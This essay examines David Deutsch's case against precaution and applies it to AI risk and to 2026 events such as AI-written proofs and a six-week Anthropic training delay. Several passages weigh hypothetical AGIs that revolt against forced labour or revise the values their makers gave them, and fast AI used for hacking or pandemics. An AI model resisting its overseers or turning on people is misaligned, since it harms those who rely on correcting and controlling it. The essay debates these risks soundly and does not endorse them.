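The results are less clear for *transition risk*, the danger of developing a technology. In a model by the economist Charles Jones, each advance is like a round of Russian roulette. Playing faster leaves the total risk unchanged, but stopping for good before the later rounds lowers it. Faster growth raises the total if running many experiments at once is more dangerous than running them in sequence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) combine the two kinds of danger and conclude, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that the safest growth rate is above zero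 as long as any state risk exists. They add in their abstract that it "may easily be high". The safest rate could still be lower than the present one, though 2PM, a business newsletter, takes the passage to mean that people escape risk by outrunning it.

The main model's result also depends heavily on its assumption that the planner always makes the best choice. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the early version, objected that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. The philosopher David Thorstad objected that the early model tied risk to consumption, when technology is the more plausible source (*Summary*). In the 2024 version, risk depends on technology, which addresses Thorstad's objection but not the one about rivalry. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could reverse their result,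 and they say the result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies.

### Can anyone know these probabilities?

Deutsch would reject all these percentages as prophecies. He writes on page 197 that no good explanation can predict an outcome, or even its probability, if new knowledge will significantly affect it. People in 1900 had never thought of nuclear power or the internet, he points out, so they didn't consider them unlikely. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson declared that the chance of new discoveries replacing the fundamental laws of physics was "exceedingly remote". Seven years earlier he had helped carry out the experiment on the speed of light that later became central to relativity.

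The objection also applies to an estimate by Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal from 1995. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), he argued in *Our Final Century* (2003) that humans have a 50 per cent chance of surviving past 2100. That chance depends on vaccines, weapons and treaties that nobody has invented yet.

Deutsch made the same case in a talk to the Oxford Transhumanists, and readers of the forum LessWrong replied in *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*. The opening post asks how Deutsch can know that a way of forecasting is biased in a particular direction if the future is unknowable, since there would be nothing to measure the bias against. It also offers the counterexample of a chess program that plays better than its opponent, who can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win.

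The chess example shows that an outcome can be predictable even when the steps towards it are not. It doesn't give a probability that civilisation will survive. People trust the program because it has won many games under fixed rules, and civilisation has no such record. But many people who use probabilities in this way don't claim to have calculated them from a theory of the future. They are Bayesians. Walker, introducing an interview with Deutsch in *Against Bayesianism*, says Bayesians hold that it is always rational to express beliefs as probabilities. To a Bayesian, "1 per cent" describes the speaker's own uncertainty.

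If Deutsch is right that nobody can assign numbers to the risks, then nobody can say they are small or falling either. The sum rule holds whatever the values are, so anyone who expects progress to last forever must also expect the risks to shrink fast enough. Deutsch can avoid this by making no forecast. One of his defenders on LessWrong takes this position, saying that optimism means people can live happily ever after if they learn how, not that they will. The position is consistent, but it doesn't help anyone decide how much to spend on preventing a particular disaster.

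Deutsch responds to a fear by criticising the explanation behind it rather than weighing probabilities. Stephen Hawking advised people to keep the Earth inconspicuous, in case visiting aliens treated them as Columbus had treated the Native Americans. Deutsch replies on page 203 that a civilisation able to travel between the stars could already make any material it wanted, so it would have no reason to plunder the Earth. He also argues that such a civilisation could not have the morals of the conquistadors, because only values like those of the Enlightenment permit sustained progress. The argument about materials is strong, but the one about morals is a conjecture on which everyone's life would depend. The method is less useful for nuclear war, because the explanation of how it could happen survives criticism and people still have to decide how much of the risk to accept.

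### Does precaution undermine itself?

In chapter 9 Deutsch defines the *precautionary principle* as the rule that people should avoid everything not known to be safe, and calls it "blind pessimism". Its opposite, blind optimism, is proceeding as if one knew nothing bad would happen. His example of blind optimism, which he says may be unfair, is the builders of the Titanic, who thought it "practically unsinkable". A blind pessimist would have kept to existing designs. Deutsch answers that ordinary ships sink too, and that there would be no existing designs if nobody had ever broken the rule.

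Deutsch then argues that the precautionary principle, which forbids everything not known to be safe, also forbids the current way of life. In hindsight, failed civilisations were so poor and ignorant that caution about innovation was the last thing they needed. Today, too, nobody can be sure that present knowledge has no dangerous gaps, or that present wealth is enough to cope with the next unforeseen problem, so the current way of life is not known to be safe.

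Deutsch's argument succeeds against the absolute rule, because a rule that forbids both sailing and staying in port gives no advice. But he admits that nobody seriously advocates it as a universal policy. In the University of East Anglia's *Are some risks just too big to take?*, the philosopher Rupert Read defends a narrower version, in which advocates of an action that could cause widespread harm have to show that it won't. Deutsch's argument still has some force against this version, since carrying on as before can also cause widespread harm, and Read's rule is one-sided if it never puts the burden of proof on people who want to wait. The fair response is to compare the dangers of going ahead with the dangers of waiting.

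Deutsch's argument shows that standing still is risky, but not that each innovation is safer than a delay. A society can postpone one technology for five years and carry on with all its other research, including research into making that technology safe. On page 204 Deutsch compares the caution of past civilisations to wearing a blindfold in dangerous waters. That analogy doesn't fit a society that delays a technology in response to a warning about a specific danger.

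In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) mentions a captain who decides not to slow down despite such warnings, and describes in more detail the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, had warned that the seals could fail in the cold, and the night before the launch they argued for a delay. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and all seven crew members died. The engineers already knew how to save the crew, and doing so required only a delay.

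Deutsch also asks whether the principle wouldn't require innovation, since innovation would always have helped in the past. He is arguing on the principle's own terms and doesn't recommend blind optimism himself. Even so, history is a poor guide to unrecoverable disasters, because people who suffered one would not have survived to record it.

### Harm and ruin

Deutsch makes an exception for such disasters in his own case for innovation. On page 201 he writes that the harm from an innovation is always finite, while the good can be unlimited, provided the innovation does not destroy the growth of knowledge. Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, builds a policy on much the same exception. The futurist Max More had objected that precautionary regulation forbids trial and error. Wood replied that regulators should allow it where a failure would cause only local "harm", because people can learn from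 the failure. Where a failure could bring global "ruin", he wanted them to take a different approach. Conjectures and Refutations' *Criticising Taleb’s Precautionary Principle Paper* (2019) illustrates the difference with a gambler, who can go back to work after losing everything, whereas the whole world would have no equivalent way to recover.

Regulators can use the distinction only if they know which innovations could be ruinous, and that can be hard to know. A regulator in 1900 would have had no reason to class research on radioactivity as potentially ruinous. The distinction helps with dangers that somebody has already described, but people still depend on general knowledge for the rest, as Deutsch says.

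It also counts very large losses as mere harm. In the comments on *Book Review*, a LessWrong summary of Deutsch's book, one reader worried that his arguments would remain true if half the world died tomorrow, as long as the survivors could go on learning. Another replied that Deutsch believes in individual rights and thinks it wrong to cut off anyone's ability to create knowledge, so every death matters. That is a reasonable defence of Deutsch's morals, but it relies on those rights, because the idea of "finite harm" doesn't explain why a recoverable disaster can still be worth almost any effort to prevent.

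Price says that the worse a disaster would be, the more unlikely it has to be before people can ignore it. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a shuttle, while the engineers the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the real chance at about 1 in 100. As a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from a technology that could threaten the species, Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights.

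Deutsch's doubts about probability count against any such figure, but they also make the rule harder to escape, because someone who thinks nobody can assign a probability cannot say that it is below one in ten million. The rule's weakness is that almost any story about the end of the world could meet so low a standard, including Hawking's aliens and stories in which people die because they delayed a cure. People therefore also need Deutsch's method of criticising explanations to decide which stories deserve attention.

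Deutsch and Rees debated these questions in October 2015 (*Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment*). Deutsch defended his principle of optimism. Rees was optimistic about technology but pessimistic about politics, and he warned of catastrophic risks. Rees (2014) had earlier cited a 1902 lecture in which H. G. Wells called the whole of the past "the beginning of a beginning", but also said it was impossible to show why something should not "utterly destroy and end the human story".

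Rees can agree with Deutsch that every catastrophe is preventable and still doubt that governments will act in time. Deutsch can reply that bad government is also a lack of knowledge, about how to design institutions and persuade people. If so, the principle of optimism covers politics too, but people would still need that knowledge before the disaster, and it may grow more slowly than knowledge of how to engineer a virus.

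Deutsch argued in the Oxford talk that the good guys will make faster progress than the bad guys. A reader defending him in *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future* explained that peaceful, cooperative societies are better at discovery. When another reader offered Nazi Germany as a counterexample, a third pointed out that Nazi policies had driven out scientists such as Einstein and Hans Bethe. The objector withdrew the example but still maintained that violent, expansionist groups can win, as European colonisers did in North America and Australia. Being ahead most of the time may be enough in an ordinary war, but the defenders would have to be ahead every time against a weapon that could kill everyone.

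## Does the argument count against precaution toward AI?

People draw on Deutsch's work to make two arguments against slowing AI. The general one is that AI brings knowledge and wealth, so any delay leaves people less able to cope with unforeseen problems. The other concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Deutsch means a program that can create explanations as a person does. He thinks such a program would be a person, able to understand exactly what humans can, and so no more dangerous in kind than they are. He also thinks present AI systems are nothing like AGI.

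Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, makes the general argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He lists Deutsch among his "patron saints", opposes sustainability and the precautionary principle, and says that people will die if AI is slowed at all. Richard Meadows, who writes the blog Deep Dish, relied on the AGI argument in a 2025 essay about why he was no longer an "AI doomer". Partly because of Deutsch's ideas, he had come to believe that AGI is not close, that "superintelligence" is an incoherent concept, and that an AGI would be open to moral reasoning.

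Deutsch makes both arguments himself. In December 2023 he spoke with the psychologist Steven Pinker on Joseph Walker's podcast, in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. Deutsch said that the faster and better AI gets, the more he likes it, and that he didn't want to lose ChatGPT just because somebody thought it would kill people. But he was talking about existing AI, and he called AGI "a wholly different type of technology".

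Deutsch's claims about AGI therefore can't support faster development of present systems. If those systems are not AGI, the claims don't bear on their safety. If they are AGI, Deutsch would call making them work for people slavery, which gives little reason to build more of them. Supporters of faster development have to rely on the general argument, and show what AI contributes and what harm a particular delay would do.

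### Why an AGI would be a person

Deutsch argues that a universal computer with enough time and memory can carry out any computation that any physical object can. The brain is a physical object, so some program would do whatever a brain does, and AGI must be possible. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch* (January 2022), Deutsch added that the brain is also a universal computer. He said its hardware can limit a mind only through speed and memory, and people could increase both with whatever technology an AGI ran on.

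Deutsch argues that understanding takes more than universal hardware, since an ordinary laptop is very nearly a universal computer and understands nothing. He thinks people also have software that can create explanations, an ability that a mind either has completely or lacks. Anyone who has it is a *universal explainer*, a being that can in principle understand anything that can be understood. Deutsch therefore rules out superhuman minds in chapter 18 of *The Beginning of Infinity*. An AGI might think faster and remember more, but it would never use an idea that humans were inherently unable to grasp.

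Patel challenged this claim with a human example. He cited a survey that put more than a fifth of Americans at the lowest level of literacy, unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch replied that the obstacle for so large a group must be software, meaning their culture and interests, and that they could learn if their circumstances changed. Patel objected that identical twins raised apart get similar IQ scores. Deutsch answered that such studies can't control for everything that affects how adults treat a child. Even if he is right, what someone can do in principle is little guide to what they can do this year, since a person who could have become a physicist with a different upbringing still can't do a physicist's work tomorrow.

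In the dialogue with Pinker, Deutsch concluded that AGIs would have rights, and that the most plausible AGI disaster is a slave revolt by machines that people had forced to work for them. Pinker asked why a machine would mind being a slave, since a system's goals are separate from its intelligence. Deutsch replied that a creative machine can't be obedient. He said that a machine built in 1900 that could not think of uranium would never have invented nuclear power. Pinker could see why a creative machine would need unrestricted knowledge, but not why it would need unrestricted goals. Deutsch said that a creative system has to choose between conflicting goals, which requires values it can change.

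This reply isn't quite enough, because a machine that has to revise its plans when choosing between steam and solar power could still judge every plan by one fixed aim, such as cheap electricity. The *orthogonality thesis* is the view that almost any aim can be combined with any level of intelligence. If it is true, an obedient AGI is possible, and so is one that pursues a badly chosen aim with great ingenuity. If Deutsch is right instead, an AGI could reconsider whatever values its makers gave it, and nobody could guarantee what it would decide.

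Deutsch told Pinker that creating an AGI without giving it the means to join society would be a crime against humanity as well as against the AGI. He said that when AGI is close, it will be "imperative to tweak our laws", including laws about education, so that AGIs do not become enemies of civilisation. This is a form of precaution, though it resembles bringing up a child more than restraining a machine.

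### Speed, numbers and aims

Deutsch's confidence rests on how well societies already bring up children. He guessed that at most one child in 100 million becomes a serious danger to society, and he thinks people can do better with AGIs. The host of the podcast *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk* says Deutsch thinks AGIs will pose no greater risk than humans. But the human record comes from people who think at similar speeds and grow up separately. When one turns out to be dangerous, the others can usually stop them.

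If something goes wrong in the upbringing of one AGI and its owner then runs a million copies, all of them will have the same fault. Deutsch's figure of one in 100 million would then be the chance of producing a million dangerous individuals at once.

Deutsch and Pinker agreed that runaway AI is implausible because new knowledge requires experiments, which take time however fast a mind thinks. Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani, hosts of the *Increments* podcast, argued about this with Meadows, who published part of the conversation in Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*. Masrani said that a human with a supercomputer is already much the same as an AGI. Either could simulate many theories of why people sleep, but both would then have to recruit volunteers and build equipment. Chugg answered that people still do most of their creative thinking in their own heads. He asked Masrani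 to imagine a second Earth where everyone had a silicon brain running at the speed of light, and Masrani agreed that the two societies would rapidly diverge.

Meadows sided with Chugg and conceded that very fast thinking would give an AGI a big advantage. Deutsch's own theory of knowledge supports the concession, because people can do much of their guessing and criticising by thinking alone. A mind 1,000 times as fast as a human one would do more than two and a half years of human thinking in a day. Its experiments would take as long as anyone else's, but it could choose them more carefully. Some work, such as mathematics or breaking into computers, needs few experiments or none.

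Deutsch answered that people could add the same fast hardware to their brains. Patel doubted that this would be easy. Engineers can put a faster chip in a data centre as soon as they have made it, but connecting it usefully to a brain could take decades longer. Even if the problem is soluble, people may not solve it in time.

The same difficulty affects the argument about aims. In the first essay, Meadows argued that morality is open to explanation, so a more advanced mind would be morally better. But he admitted that his faith in Deutsch's ideas had been "wavering", and he raised a serious objection himself. Humans are universal explainers too, and by his figure they have bred and killed about two trillion animals since factory farming began. He wondered what an AGI's "pulling the wings off flies" phase would be like. In his reply to readers, he fell back on the narrower claim that an AGI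 could always explain its goals. One of those readers had already pointed out that a machine whose goal was to turn everything into paperclips could explain its goals too.

Even if universal explainers converge on good values, they may do great harm first. Deutsch told Pinker that civilisation is already in serious danger from human bad actors, so AGIs that were no more dangerous than humans could still pose a very large risk. His argument is a good answer to the fear that AGIs would have thoughts people could never understand, but a much weaker answer to the fear that they would act before people understood their thinking.

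### What the proofs of 2026 change

Deutsch has consistently said that present systems are not AGI. In December 2023 he saw no sign of AGI and said that ChatGPT was not creative, adding that even a calculator can produce a number nobody has seen before. In *The Spectator*'s profile *David Deutsch* (December 2025), he said that AI developers were "nowhere near" AGI and that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, were not the way to reach it. The programme of TCS's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* lists the limitations of those models as his subject at a discussion on 30 July 2026.

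Much of the strongest evidence against him came after that. In *Mathematics and AI*, the Oxford computer scientist Goldberg (2026) writes that she did not believe AI could solve major mathematical problems until she saw it happen at the end of July. Within two months, people could solve some difficult problems, including a few she had failed to solve, by typing a single request. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and its model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The formal proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Pagel 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*).

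Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The problem, open since the late 1970s, concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent, whose definitions look very similar. The determinant is quick to calculate, but the proofs establish that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

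These results refute the claim that present systems can't create knowledge. The comparison with a calculator fails too, because a calculator follows a known procedure, and nobody had a procedure for proving either theorem. But Deutsch could give up the claim about knowledge and keep his theory. He already holds that evolution created the knowledge in genes without understanding anything. He told Patel that a wolf chasing a rabbit through an unfamiliar forest does things no wolf has done before, and that this takes no creativity, because the wolf's genes contain a sophisticated program for such situations. By the same reasoning, a proof would be the product of sophisticated knowledge that a model absorbed in training. Goldberg's explanation fits this, since she thinks a key ingredient is that the models have taken in all past mathematics.

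On this view, AI systems create knowledge but not explanations. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, notes a common worry that OpenAI's recent proofs give no insight. Mathematicians care about this because, as Bill Thurston put it, mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", and theorems by themselves are not enough (quoted in Bessis, 2026, *The fall of the theorem economy*). But people also write proofs that convince without enlightening, and nobody concludes that those people can't explain things. Finding a hard proof also seems to involve guessing at intermediate steps and rejecting the ones that fail, which is close to Deutsch's description of thinking.

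A better defence of his position is that mathematics is unusually suited to machines. The sociologist Collins, in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, argues that computers can make discoveries in closed domains, where the rules are fixed or somebody has already cleaned the data. Scientists at the frontier have to agree on what counts as data and invent language for what they find. Meadows likewise expected AI to excel wherever someone can check the answer, so the proofs are roughly what his account predicts. He had relied on an essay by the writer Sarah Constantin to distinguish human insight from trial and error. But Constantin no longer stands by that essay, and in *Rethinking AI* she says she now thinks the industry will eventually create real minds.

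Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Deutsch to suppose that a future GPT-8 solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had solved it. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch agreed that this would change his mind, because human thinking is mainly about choosing what to pursue. The 2026 proofs don't pass that test. The requests Goldberg describes specify the problem to solve, and mathematicians chose the Riemann hypothesis long before any computer existed.

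A system that fails the test can still be dangerous, however. If people choose the problems it works on, some will choose harmful ones. Pinker gave the example of someone using AI to engineer a supervirus, and said nobody knows whether the defenders would outsmart the attackers. Nobody could hope to reason with a system that had no values of its own, either. Deutsch's reassurance about people applies to present systems only to the extent that they resemble people.

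Deutsch recommends ordinary engineering for these systems. He told Pinker that driverless cars raise a political question about how safe they must be, and that engineers can meet the standard once people have set it. That leaves plenty of room for testing and regulation. But driverless cars kill a few people at a time when they fail, so the comparison doesn't help much in setting a standard for an AI system that could help someone start a pandemic.

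The proofs support the general argument, since they show that AI can add to knowledge very quickly. But Litt (2026) warns in *A beginning for mathematics* that human understanding of mathematics could stall even if AI becomes superhuman at it, unless universities change how they work. He expects mathematicians to avoid this. Goldberg fears the field will have no room for the young people who would otherwise lead it in 20 years. Faster AI could therefore shrink the large research community that Deutsch's strategy requires, even as it adds to knowledge.

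### A delay of six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks. It did so to improve security and alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend). Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

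Anthropic's delay looks more like error correction than stasis by Deutsch's standards, though this is an inference from his theory, not a judgement he has made. Anthropic did not suppress new ideas, as a static society would, but postponed one step so that its researchers could look for mistakes before taking it. Deutsch told *The Spectator* that rational societies make more and larger mistakes because they try more ideas, and that good cultures correct them. Someone could take this as advice to go ahead and fix mistakes later, which is good advice when there will be a chance to fix them. A company that isn't sure it will have that chance has a reason to look for mistakes first.

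Deutsch does object to studying safety too early. He told Pinker that an AGI safety researcher is like a starship safety researcher, since nobody knows what technology AGIs or starships will use. But Anthropic's researchers can study models that already exist, and the next model will probably have much in common with them.

Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on what they learn. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The delay in training was due to end in January, but the pause on releases had a condition instead of an end date, and a cautious company could keep finding fault with its filters for years. To keep the pause from becoming stasis, Anthropic would need to say how good the filters have to be,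 so that other people could criticise the standard and tell when the company had met it.

The general argument still has some force, because six weeks without a better model could mean a later treatment for some disease, and Andreessen is right that delays can lead to deaths. Deutsch complained to Pinker that anyone who puts the chance of AI doom at even one in a million has lost the argument, because the other side will say that this is far too high and that people must do whatever it takes to prevent it. The case for a six-week delay doesn't depend on that reasoning, because the harm from the delay is limited and people can weigh it against what the researchers expect to find. If the researchers found nothing, it would be hard to justify another six weeks on the same grounds.
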